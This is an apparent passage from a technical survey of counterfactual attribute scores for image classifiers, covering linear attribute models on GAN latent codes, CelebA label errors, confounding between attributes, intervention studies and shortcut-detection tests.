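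These figures are good, but an AUROC measures only how well a model ranks pictures. Halving all of a model's coefficients leaves its AUROC unchanged, yet in the lipstick example it cut the attribute score by more than 40%. An AUROC also doesn't show how often a model is wrong about a rare attribute. A model with an AUROC of 0.99 can have a cut-off that finds 95% of bald people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 faces with 25 bald ones, it would flag about 24 correctly and 49 wrongly.

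A linear model may read a code poorly even when the code allows faithful reconstruction. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used networks already trained to represent image content as encoders, without changing them, and trained decoders to reconstruct images from their output. They reported how accurately a linear model could classify photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 object categories from each kind of code. Accuracy was 84.5% for the encoder DINOv2, 79.1% for SigLIP2 and 68.0% for MAE. It was about 8% for SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images. Among the three representation encoders, MAE gave the best reconstructions and the lowest linear accuracy.

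Such an encoder looks promising for attribute scores, but its codes are long. DINOv2 describes a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture has colour values. With only 10,000 labelled faces, a linear model would almost certainly be able to separate the classes perfectly by accident. A researcher could average the 256 vectors into one, but this would lose some information about where things are in the picture. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) also avoids feeding every number of a large code to its linear test, because so many parameters make the fitting harder.

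### Where the errors come from

An attribute model can fail because the attribute is non-linear in the code or because the code has lost the relevant information. Goldwasser and Hooker's comparison of logistic models with convolutional networks can't distinguish these causes, because the networks worked from pixels and so could both fit non-linear relationships and use information the code may have lost. One could separate the causes by training a small neural network on the same codes and an image network on the reconstructed photographs. If the small network clearly beats the logistic model, the attribute is non-linear in the code. If the image network does worse on the reconstructions than on the originals, information has been lost.

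Non-linearity can give a score the wrong sign. For example, a logistic model's prediction of "medium-length hair" can only rise or only fall as hair gets longer, so the score will have the wrong sign for some faces.

If the code has lost information about lipstick, the model will rely on features that tend to accompany it, such as eye makeup, and the lipstick score will reflect changes in those features instead. If nothing in the code is related to the attribute, the prediction stays close to the attribute's overall frequency, and the score stays near zero however the picture changes. *On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning* (2025) found that short codes preserved smiles but did not consistently capture ethnicity, while longer codes retained more. Goldwasser and Hooker's face experiments also carry this risk, because StyleGAN3 reconstructs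 some photographs poorly.

When an attribute has few positive examples, its coefficients are unstable, so refitting the model to a different sample of faces would change the scores. Some rare attributes are easy enough to learn anyway. *Adapters as Data* (2026) fitted Ridge directions to 5,734 adapters, small additions to an image generator's weights that each make it draw one particular person. Only about 2.5% of these people, roughly 140, were bald, yet moving along the baldness direction changed the hair smoothly. Across attributes, the edits were worse when the model's AUROC on held-out data was lower. They were clean for gender and eyeglasses but barely visible for an oval face.

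The poor result for oval faces may have more to do with labels than with numbers. Wu and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,000 images, and the two disagreed about this attribute on 466 of them. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA. The dataset's own labels differed within 10 of these pairs for eyeglasses, 159 for lipstick, 190 for "Young" and 860 for a pointy nose.

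The two annotators had agreed on "high cheekbones" no more often than chance, yet it differed in only 343 pairs and had a high AUROC of 0.943 in the diffusion autoencoder. CelebA's labellers must therefore have followed a fairly consistent visual cue, plausibly smiling.

For the attributes on which people mostly agree, Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's labels against a consensus of two people. The table shows some of the results.

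| Attribute | "Yes" labels that were wrong | "No" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |

The "facial hair" attribute, which ranked first in Goldwasser and Hooker's results for gender, includes two of the worst labels. Merging labels may have corrected some mistakes, since a face wrongly labelled as having a goatee may still have a beard. It would not correct the "no beard" errors, in which a face without a beard counts as having one.

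Estimates for the whole dataset are harder to interpret. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimates that 85% of CelebA's labels are correct, based on a human check of equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels for each attribute. The "yes" labels were wrong more often, but most attributes are absent from most faces, so accuracy over all the labels is probably higher. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) used an automatic method on part of the dataset and estimated that 15% of images, or about 30,000, are mislabelled. This is a share of images, so it can't be compared directly with the 85% accuracy for individual labels. If 15% of individual labels were wrong at random, nearly every image would have at least one error among its 40 labels.

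Random label errors shrink a score by an amount that one can calculate. Let a be the share of faces without the attribute that carry a "yes" label, and b the share of faces with it that carry a "no" label. A well-fitted model then predicts

p_label = a + (1 − a − b) p_true

so the difference between two predictions shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b. Suppose 25 of 1,000 faces carry the label "bald". By Wu and colleagues' error rates, about 14 of those 25 really are bald, and so are 4 of the other 975. This makes a about 0.01 and b about 0.22, and the score for baldness loses nearly a quarter of its size.

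Real label errors are often systematic, which is worse than random errors. If labellers tended to mark men with very short hair as bald, the model will learn to detect very short hair, and its baldness score will measure that. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

### Predictions for counterfactual codes

An attribute model with accurate labels and high held-out accuracy can still fail on a counterfactual. The test photographs resemble the training photographs, but the search for a counterfactual can move the latent code away from the codes typical of such photographs.

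For example, a code might have two entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Faces with lipstick are higher by 1 in the first entry, on average, and no different in the second. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the best coefficients are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the two groups' averages, which gives (5.3, −4.7). The second entry gets a large negative weight because subtracting it removes variation that the two entries share. This makes the model more accurate on ordinary faces, in which the entries usually rise and fall together. But if the search lowers the second entry by 1 and leaves the first alone, the weighted sum rises by 4.7. That is enough to raise a prediction from 0.10 to 0.92, even though the picture may show no more lipstick than before.

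*Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) describes a related problem in face editing. A support vector machine may rely on a few entries that separate the training examples especially well, and these shortcuts can fail when an edit moves the code far. The paper also uses a simpler direction, the difference between the two groups' average codes, which would be (1, 0) in the example above.

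*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tests linear models on unfamiliar pictures. The researchers drew scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and fitted Ridge models to predict each figure's position from the output of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Within one style, predicted and true positions had an average correlation of 0.91. When a model fitted to one style was applied to the other, the correlation fell to 0.65. The predicted values were much less reliable than their ranking. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell as low as −58.8 because the codes had different scales in the two styles. An attribute score is the difference between two predicted amounts, so a model that still roughly ranks unfamiliar pictures could produce very misleading scores. However, a change of drawing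 style is probably larger than the changes made in most counterfactual searches.

Kutluozen and colleagues also did the reverse and used a linear model to predict the codes from CelebA's 40 labels. The model explained 17% of the variation in DINOv3's codes and 19% in those of CLIP, another image encoder. The codes can therefore vary a great deal in ways that the labels don't describe. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for StyleGAN3's W space.

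InterFaceGAN suggests a rough limit on how far a code can move from an attribute's boundary. In PGGAN, faces stopped looking like the same person beyond about 5 units, and fewer than one in a million random codes lie that far away. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and found a linear direction for picture quality. A similar quality model could be added as an extra attribute, and a large drop in its prediction would be a reason to distrust the other scores for that image. A more direct check is to have people label a few hundred counterfactual images and measure the attribute models' accuracy on them.

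## Does the classifier respond to the attributes that score highest?

Goldwasser and Hooker say their global scores "highlight the overall features driving model predictions", but the scores support a weaker claim. A high score for earrings shows that the prediction for earrings changed while the search was changing the classifier's answer. The classifier may have responded to the earrings or to something else that tends to change with them. Finding out which requires an intervention, in which someone changes one attribute on purpose and observes what happens to the classifier's output.

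### How a score can credit the wrong attribute

Suppose latent codes have two entries. The first, z₁, controls lipstick and is the only entry the classifier uses. The lipstick model has β = (2, 0), and for simplicity the classifier's output equals this model's prediction. The second entry, z₂, records earrings only roughly, because encoding a photograph often loses small objects. In the labelled photographs, people who wear lipstick usually wear earrings too, so lipstick helps to predict earrings, and the fitted earrings model has β = (1.2, 0.8). Both models have zero intercepts.

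The search starts from a face with the code (1, 0) and lowers z₁ by 2. It leaves z₂ unchanged because z₂ has no effect on the classifier. The lipstick model's weighted sum falls by 4 and the earrings model's by 2.4, which gives scores of −0.76 and −0.54. Earrings would rank high on a chart of this decision even though the classifier does not respond to them.

The table compares the search with two interventions meant to remove the earrings.

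| Change to the code | New code | Earrings prediction | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Search for a counterfactual | (−1, 0) | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Subtract the earrings vector (1.2, 0.8) | (−0.2, −0.8) | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Subtract twice (0, 1) | (1, −2) | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The first intervention flips the classifier's answer, but this does not confirm the score, because the intervention also lowers z₁ by 1.2, and that alone changes the output. The second intervention leaves lipstick unchanged. It reduces the earrings prediction by nearly half, and the classifier's output does not change.

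The search and the first intervention agree because both depend on the product β_a·∇f(G(z)). A short gradient step changes an attribute's weighted sum in proportion to this product, as derived earlier, and a short step along β_a changes the classifier's output in proportion to it too. Editing along an attribute's own coefficient vector therefore repeats the measurement instead of testing it, at least for small steps. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that one could build counterfactuals by making such edits until the prediction changes. In this example, that would produce a valid counterfactual with the misleading caption "no earrings".

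A proper test has to hold lipstick fixed, so its reliability depends on the lipstick model. If that model had the slightly wrong vector (2, 0.4), the direction that keeps its prediction constant would be (−0.2, 1) instead of (0, 1). Adding earrings with a step of (−0.2, 1) would lower z₁ by 0.2 and the classifier's output from 0.88 to 0.83, so earrings would seem to count slightly against the answer.

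An attribute may also occupy more than one direction. Bender and colleagues studied a linear classifier of blond hair that had learned to rely on gender. Removing the gender direction from its input and retraining it eliminated 23% of its errors on balanced test data, while retraining it on counterfactual images eliminated 71%. They attribute the difference to large image models spreading a concept over several redundant directions. If so, an edit can change the lipstick in an image without changing the lipstick model's prediction.

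### Earrings that vanish and earrings that only seem to

The earrings score of −0.54 could arise in two ways. In one, the altered face still wears its earrings, and the linear model predicts that they are absent only because the lipstick is gone. This is an error in the attribute model, and anyone can see it by looking at the picture.

In the other case, the earrings do vanish. The generator also learned from photographs in which lipstick and earrings go together, so lowering z₁ may erase both. The score then describes the picture correctly, but the classifier still didn't respond to the earrings. The picture alone doesn't show this, so someone has to put the earrings back with an image editor and run the classifier again. If the classifier's decision stays changed, removing the earrings wasn't needed to change it. Ha and Bender's experiment with added glasses, described earlier, was a test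 of this kind.

### Editing faces to test a smile classifier

Researchers intervened along attribute directions several years before Goldwasser and Hooker proposed their scores. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) examined a smile detector. They trained a GAN with 128-dimensional latent codes on CelebA, and an encoder to recover the codes from images. For each attribute, they encoded 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without, then fitted a linear classifier to 80% of the codes. The attribute's direction d_a is the classifier's coefficient vector, scaled to length 1.

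They chose the photographs so that smiles were equally common in both groups, because smiling is correlated with several other labels in CelebA. They balanced the "male" label in the same way. In the earrings example, making lipstick equally common among people with and without earrings would remove the reason for the model's weight on z₁. Balancing works only for labelled attributes, though, and each additional attribute leaves fewer suitable photographs.

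Their sensitivity measure is the average change in the classifier's output after a step along the direction:

S_a = average over z of [f(G(z + d_a)) − f(G(z))]

They also tried shorter steps and steps in the opposite direction. The output changed roughly in proportion to the length of the step, and it changed more for faces the classifier was undecided about (an output between 0.3 and 0.7). Edits to youth, blond hair, stubble and makeup could each flip the classifier's answer even when the mouth looked almost unchanged.

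The classifier's errors on real photographs give a rough idea of how it treats makeup, beards and age.

| Photographs | Unsmiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces classified as unsmiling |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy makeup | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Beard | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| No beard | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Young | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| Not young | 17.7% | 8.2% |

When the classifier is wrong, it tends to label faces with makeup "smiling" and faces with beards "not smiling". But its errors for women and men differ in much the same way, so these figures can't show whether makeup, beards or something else about the faces is responsible. Editing the images should settle this.

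Denton and colleagues give two possible explanations for a large sensitivity. The classifier may respond to the edited attribute, which is a fault if the attribute should be irrelevant, as hair colour is to smiling. Or the edit may have changed something else that the classifier responds to. The second explanation is a concern for their own images, because adding makeup often changed the style or colour of the hair, and sometimes altered its length or removed a beard.

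To separate the two readings, they proposed asking people which other attributes seem to differ between the original and the edited face, but they left that study for later and relied on their own inspection of the pictures. Their results are good evidence that something other than the mouth affects the smile classifier, but weaker evidence that it is makeup.

### Matched faces rated by people

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a large rating study of this kind to investigate why gender classifiers make more mistakes on some groups of people. In an earlier study, commercial systems had the highest error rates for women with dark skin on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of members of six African and Scandinavian parliaments. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers of their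 own, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced set of faces. Both showed the same pattern on a replica of the benchmark.

Those portraits are ordinary photographs, in which attributes are correlated. Very few of the men have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men could therefore seem to misclassify women because of their dark skin.

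Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces with StyleGAN2 to separate the attributes. They had people rate 5,000 random faces, then fitted linear models to the latent codes, using ridge regression for age, gender, skin colour and hair length, and support vector machines for facial hair, makeup and smiling. The human ratings made a labelling network like InterFaceGAN's unnecessary.

They then made each direction perpendicular to the coefficient vectors of all the other attributes, a version of the projection described earlier. Without this step, shortening the hair also made faces more masculine, a side effect that the projection removed in their examples.

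Next they created 1,000 sets of eight matched faces. For each set, a program drew a random code and moved it to a point where the models for skin colour, hair length and gender were all neutral. From there it generated a face for every combination of two skin colours, two genders and two hair lengths. It shifted skin colour and gender to either side of neutral, and either left hair length at neutral or shortened it. One set might contain a light-skinned man with short hair, the same face with longer hair, a dark-skinned version of each, and four female counterparts.

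The generated faces didn't always have the intended attributes, so people rated these 8,000 faces too. Across the two rounds, 13,000 images were each rated five times for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and realism. The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost a little over 6,000 dollars, at 1.2 cents each. The analysis used the perceived attributes instead of the intended ones, so a face intended to be a woman's counted as a man's if people saw a man.

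This solves one half of the earrings problem. Raters would notice that the earrings were still there, whatever a linear model predicted.

Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous and excluded children and teenagers to match the parliamentary portraits, which left 5,335 faces. Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Within groups of the same gender and hair length, skin colour had no consistent effect.

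They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the ratings whether a classifier would make a mistake:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + Σ β_j x_j

Each x_j is 1 if a face falls into a given category, such as "short hair", and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_j estimates the effect of that category with the others held constant. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had clear effects, but the effect of skin colour was negligible.

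The parliamentary portraits suggest adding photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour, along with more children and teenagers, on whom the classifiers did badly in a separate comparison.

Balakrishnan and colleagues state three assumptions required to read the coefficients as causal effects. The additive formula must fit reasonably well, the regression must include every relevant attribute, and it must leave out attributes that are consequences of the one in question, because these would absorb part of its effect. For example, if making a face female also adds makeup, including makeup in the regression makes the effect of gender look smaller.

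The study contains signs of trouble with all three. Age affected errors differently for men and women, which an additive formula can't represent. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which may be why longer hair did not make men harder to classify. The most serious problem is that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, and earrings were not one of the rated attributes.

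Earrings could make it easier for a gender classifier to recognise dark-skinned women as women, which would hide errors in the group that had the most errors in ordinary photographs. The finding that skin colour hardly matters is therefore less secure than the finding that hair length matters. StyleGAN2 also learned mostly from white faces, so its dark-skinned faces may not represent real ones well. The result applies to two research classifiers, not to the commercial systems in the earlier study.

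The regression also predicts the classifier's errors instead of its output, so it could miss a feature that strongly affects the classifier. For example, a feature that pushes every face towards "male" causes mistakes on women and prevents mistakes on men, so its average effect on errors across both groups could be near zero. Regressing the classifier's output on the ratings would be a better way to find out what it responds to.

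Another objection is that it may not be possible to change gender or race on its own. Denton and colleagues refused to edit the "male" label, partly because the edit would change many stereotyped features together. They cited critics who deny that social groups can act as single causes, and recommended editing only observable features of the face. Balakrishnan and colleagues limit their claims to gender as onlookers perceive it. That is reasonable for synthetic faces, but an edit from "male" to "female" still changes many visible features at once, and its measured effect depends on which of them the raters recorded.

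### Necessity and sufficiency

The studies so far report average effects. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, ask two narrower questions. How often does an image lose a favourable answer when it loses an attribute? And how often does an image with an unfavourable answer gain a favourable one when it gains the attribute? They call the first proportion necessity and the second sufficiency:

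necessity = P(answer would be "no" without a | image has a, answer is "yes")

sufficiency = P(answer would be "yes" with a | image lacks a, answer is "no")

For example, if a classifier calls 100 faces with heavy makeup attractive, and removing the makeup changes its answer for 30 of them, the necessity of makeup is 0.30. If it calls another 100 faces without makeup unattractive, and adding makeup changes its answer for 60 of them, the sufficiency of makeup is 0.60. The two numbers can differ a lot because they are measured on different faces, and an attribute score averaged over both groups would hide the difference.

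Alipour and colleagues make the altered faces with a "shift predictor", a small neural network that takes a StyleGAN2 code and a list of desired attributes and returns a new code. It is trained to produce faces that a separate attribute classifier labels with the desired attributes, and to keep the new code close to the original.

The first test of the scores used a model whose workings were known, a logistic regression that rates attractiveness from six attributes: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness. Increasing maleness, moustache or baldness, which had negative coefficients, was most likely to remove an "attractive" rating, while increasing youth or makeup, which had large positive coefficients, was most likely to produce one. The scores passed this test, but it was easy because the regression could use only the six attributes they covered.

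The scores for an ordinary neural network, computed from 200 generated faces, looked similar. The changes most likely to turn an unattractive rating into a favourable one were adding makeup, youth or blond hair and reducing maleness or baldness.

The formulas come from causal inference, but the scores are causal only if each edit changes only the attribute it is meant to change. Alipour and colleagues assume that the six attributes are independent, which is plainly false in CelebA. They acknowledge that their method does not effectively separate the attributes' effects. In the earrings example, a shift predictor that removed the lipstick along with the earrings would give earrings a high necessity score for a classifier that never uses them.

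### Finding attributes that nobody labelled

Every method described so far starts from a list of attributes, so it cannot detect an attribute missing from the list, such as hair length in CelebA. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which starts from the classifier instead.

StylEx trains a StyleGAN2 together with an encoder and uses the classifier during training. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image as an extra input. The training loss also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and its reconstruction, so the generator is penalised for dropping small details that affect the classifier's decision. An off-the-shelf generator is trained without this penalty, so attribute scores based on it may miss those details.

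A procedure called AttFind then searches the generator's channel settings, the StyleSpace coordinates described at the start. For a chosen answer, such as "old", it works as follows.

1. Take a set of images to which the classifier gives some other answer.
2. For each image, change one coordinate at a time, up and then down, and record how the classifier's output for "old" changes.
3. Pick the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, ignoring coordinates whose effect has no consistent direction.
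4. Remove the images that this change already explains, and repeat with the rest.

People name each coordinate only afterwards, by looking at the edited pictures. In a user study, every participant who described the top coordinate for an age classifier used the word "glasses".

The paper also measured how many images changed class after edits to at most ten coordinates. It compared StylEx with two simpler methods that used an ordinary StyleGAN2. One chose coordinates with AttFind, and the other chose them by their association with the labels, as in *StyleSpace Analysis*.

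| Classifier | Chosen by association with labels | Chosen by effect, ordinary generator | Chosen by effect, StylEx generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first two columns matter for attribute scores because they show that coordinates correlated with a label in the data often have little effect on a classifier of that label. Testing the effect directly finds much better coordinates. The last two columns show when it matters to train the generator with the classifier. This made almost no difference on faces, so Goldwasser and Hooker's use of an ordinary StyleGAN3 is less of a concern. On retinal photographs, a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking eyes, so no search could have found the signs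 of disease.

A single StylEx coordinate can change two attributes at once, and the name people choose for it may describe the less important one. A generator trained to produce particular classifier outputs might also learn to add faint patterns that affect the classifier but that viewers don't notice, though the user study suggests that most of the top coordinates make visible changes.

Unlabelled attributes are especially valuable in medicine, where nobody knows in advance what a classifier may have learned. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the eye, retinal images and chest X-rays. Some of the attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others were surprising. Underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of abnormality,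 and eye makeup, which a researcher would be unlikely to list as an attribute for anaemia, was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin.

Lang and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists to consider, and say that the method is not designed to infer causes. An edit that changes the classifier's output is evidence about how the classifier behaves, but it doesn't explain why makeup and low haemoglobin were associated in the patients' data.

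### Can explanations find a planted shortcut?

Researchers can check an explanation more directly if they know what the classifier uses. To arrange this, they plant a shortcut, an irrelevant feature that predicts the right answer in the training data. They then confirm that the classifier has learned the shortcut and see whether the explanation method finds it.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, did this for four methods that make counterfactual images. In their simplest test, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, but it learned to use the background, whose brightness was correlated with the square's in training. The table shows three results for each method: how often it changed the classifier's answer, how often those changes also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier,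 and how often the background changed. The last figure is a percentage of the rate at which the background really dominated the decision, so it can exceed 100.

| Method | Answer changed | Also worked on the imitation | Background changed, relative to its true role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3% | 100% | 37% |
| DiME | 32% | 28% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 24% | 37% | 7% |
| SCE (their own) | 100% | 96% | 104% |

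DiME's result is the most worrying for attribute scores. It often changed the classifier's answer, but none of its successful counterfactuals registered as a change of background. Attribute scores computed from those pictures would be close to zero for background, the one feature that mattered, however good the attribute models were. Most of DiME's changes also failed on the imitation network, which suggests that they exploited quirks of the original classifier, as adversarial examples do.

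SCE avoids many of these quirks by searching with a smoothed imitation of the classifier. It also makes several counterfactuals for each image, forcing later ones to differ from earlier ones. For a blond-hair classifier, these counterfactuals showed that either darkening the hair or making the face more masculine could change the answer. A search that stops at its first counterfactual, as Counterfactual Attacks does, would find only one of these changes for any given face.

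The imitation test isn't conclusive either. Bender and colleagues (2026) point out that some meaningless patterns fool both networks, and they attribute part of SCE's high success rate on faces to such masks and textures.

The same paper uses a planted shortcut to test the ranking of directions described earlier, which counts an edit only if it changes the real classifier's answer and moves the intended component. The researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on data in which jets of water indicated the class. They then used Lasso regression to predict the classifier's output from a dictionary of 6,144 directions, and kept the directions with non-zero coefficients as candidates. They generated a picture for every edit that the regression predicted would change the answer, and ran both checks on it.

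The water jet had the most predicted changes of answer. The linear model predicted 444, the real classifier changed its answer in 109 cases, and in 92 of those the intended component had also moved. A direction with the automatic name "hertfordshire" had the second-most predicted changes, 309, but only 4 were confirmed. A ranking based on the linear model alone would put this direction just behind the water jet, which is the real shortcut, much as earrings come just behind lipstick in the worked example.

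Retraining the classifier to ignore the suspicious directions gave independent support. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on boats without a water jet, where the shortcut had been unhelpful, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on boats with one. However, the researchers had used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the training images. The dictionary was therefore certain to contain a direction matching this shortcut, and a shortcut that no direction describes would be harder to find.

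In a test on synthetic images that each contained several three-digit numbers, the classifier was meant to detect 128 but could also use 713. Those two numbers ranked first and second in a dictionary of about a thousand directions, and no other direction had any confirmed changes.

Shortcuts are harder to find automatically when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of repairing classifiers when nearly all the training and validation images contain the shortcut. Spectral Relevance Analysis, which looks for shortcuts by clustering heat maps, worked less well when features were complex or counterexamples were very rare. Retraining on counterfactual images was the most consistently effective repair, which suggests that these images carry usable information about shortcuts.

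A planted shortcut can also test whether the size of a score is meaningful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a suitable design for a different kind of explanation. It adds a small patch to some training images, at four frequencies, and then to test photographs of ships. The more the classifier relies on the patch, the more of those ships it should mistake for dogs, and the more weight an explanation method should give the patch.

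A good test of attribute scores would compare two classifiers trained on the same kind of faces, one that can succeed only by using lipstick and another that can succeed only by using earrings. The worked example suggests that comparing their charts would be more informative than looking at either alone. For the lipstick classifier, the search lowers z₁ by 2, which changes the weighted sums by −4 for lipstick and −2.4 for earrings. For an earrings classifier that depends on z₂, a search that lowers z₂ by 2 changes the sums by 0 for lipstick and −1.6 for earrings. Earrings get a substantial score in both cases, but lipstick gets one only when the classifier uses it.

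## Do the scores describe the classifier's internal reasoning?

Even if attribute scores could reliably tell a classifier that uses lipstick from one that uses earrings, they might not describe how either classifier works out its answer. Someone who sees "lipstick" at the top of a chart could take it to mean any of the following:

- The counterfactual image shows less lipstick than the original.
- The classifier's output depends on lipstick, so changing only the lipstick would change the output.
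- The classifier represents lipstick internally, as some pattern in its activations, and computes its answer from that pattern.

The scores measure the difference between the images, to the extent that the attribute models are accurate. They suggest that the output depends on lipstick, which a researcher can check by editing images. They provide almost no evidence that the classifier represents lipstick internally. A classifier might respond only to the amount of red in the lower third of the picture, in which case its output would depend on lipstick even though nothing inside it distinguished lipstick from a red scarf.

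### Different classifiers, identical scores

Two classifiers get identical scores whenever the search reaches the same altered image for both. If they give the same output for every image the generator can produce, their gradients with respect to the code are also the same, so searches with the same starting code, optimiser and stopping rule will reach the same image.

The earrings example shows how different two such classifiers can be. Entry z₁ of the latent code controls lipstick, z₂ roughly records earrings, and the log-odds of the classifier's answer are 2z₁. Suppose two networks can both recover z₁ and z₂ from a generated face.

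| | Activations in the inner layer | Log-odds of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | z₁ | twice the activation, 2z₁ |
| Network B | z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | sum of the activations, 2z₁ |

For any given face, networks A and B give the same answer, so they get the same scores. But network A's inner layer discards z₂, which contains all the code's information about earrings, while network B's inner layer keeps it, since z₂ is half the difference between B's two activations.

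Two real classifiers would rarely agree on every generated image, but close agreement would usually produce similar scores. They could also differ on real photographs in ways that the scores can't reveal. For example, if one responds to a photographer's watermark and the generator never produces watermarks, no search in latent space will uncover that response.

### Regressions that involve the classifier

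Attribute models do not use the classifier, but other explanation methods fit linear models that do. These methods are easy to confuse because they all connect images, attributes and decisions.

| Model | What goes in | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute model | latent code | human label |
| Linear stand-in for the classifier | latent code | classifier's output |
| Attribute-based imitation | human labels | classifier's output |
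| Concept vector | classifier's activations | human label or measurement |

Only concept vectors are fitted to activations from inside the classifier.

In *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021) approximated classifiers with linear models. They drew random codes from the W space of a StyleGAN2, generated an image from each, and ran the classifier on it. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the classifier's answer from the code. Moving a patient's code along the regression's coefficient vector produces a series of images with rising or falling predictions. In one knee X-ray, the joint space gradually narrowed and bony spurs appeared, much as in the patient's real X-rays from later visits. Because the vector comes from the classifier's own answers, the series is specific to that classifier.

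The evidence that the stand-ins behave like the classifiers is weak. For knee X-rays, the classifier had an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC above) of 89% and the stand-in had 80%. For images of tumour tissue, the figures were 92% and 95%. The paper doesn't state what the stand-in's answers were compared with, but it was probably the medical labels, as for the classifier. If so, the stand-in's higher AUC on tumours isn't evidence that it imitates the classifier well, because a perfect imitation would have had the same AUC as the classifier on the same images.

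Equal AUCs wouldn't prove agreement either. For example, one model might rank two tumour images (T₁ and T₂) and two healthy ones (H₁ and H₂) in the order T₁, H₁, T₂, H₂, from most to least suspicious, while another ranks them T₂, H₂, T₁, H₁. Both rank the tumour image higher in three of the four pairs of a tumour and a healthy image, so both have an AUC of 75%. Yet if each model flags its top two images, they disagree about all four. A direct measure, such as the share of images to which the classifier and stand-in assign the same label, would avoid this problem.

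*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does report that share. Its method imitates a classifier in two stages. First, a linear model predicts the classifier's answer from yes-or-no attributes labelled by people, with an L1 penalty to limit how many attributes it uses. A second linear model then adds a small number of unlabelled features, taken from the classifier's own activations, to account for what the attributes did not explain. The attributes come first because the activations alone could reproduce the classifier's answers, leaving nothing for the attributes to explain.

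Ramaswamy and colleagues used labelled attributes to predict the answers of a network that sorted photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes. Six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of the answers, against an upper bound of 97.7% obtained by predicting them from the network's own features. With 16 categories of scene, 29 attributes reproduced only 46.2% of the answers, and the upper bound was 78.0%. These attributes reproduced 99% of the "home or hotel" answers but none of the answers in seven other categories, possibly because the labelled photographs over-represented some categories. Adding eight unlabelled features raised the total to over 75%.

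Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of named attributes and then chooses its answer from those predictions alone, so its reasoning is supposed to be known. The model identified bird species from 112 attributes, such as the colours of different parts of the bird. Human labels for the same attributes reproduced 29.4% of its answers, only slightly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. The model's attribute predictions were graded values rather than yes or no, and the extra detail seems to have carried other information about the species.

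For each species, they also compared the imitation's ten most heavily weighted attributes with those in the model's own final layer. On average, only two appeared on both lists. The imitation got most answers wrong, which may be enough to explain the mismatch, but the result is still a reason not to infer a model's internal weights from a regression on its outputs.

ELUDE's unlabelled remainder has no counterpart in attribute scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the extra features and found themes, such as castle-like buildings, that they could add to the list of attributes. A chart of scores doesn't show that an attribute is missing, as the hair length example showed. One could compute a similar remainder for a counterfactual by measuring how much of the movement z' − z is perpendicular to every coefficient vector. It would normally be large,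 because with 26 attributes in 512 dimensions, a random movement has only about 5% of its squared length in the space that the attributes span.
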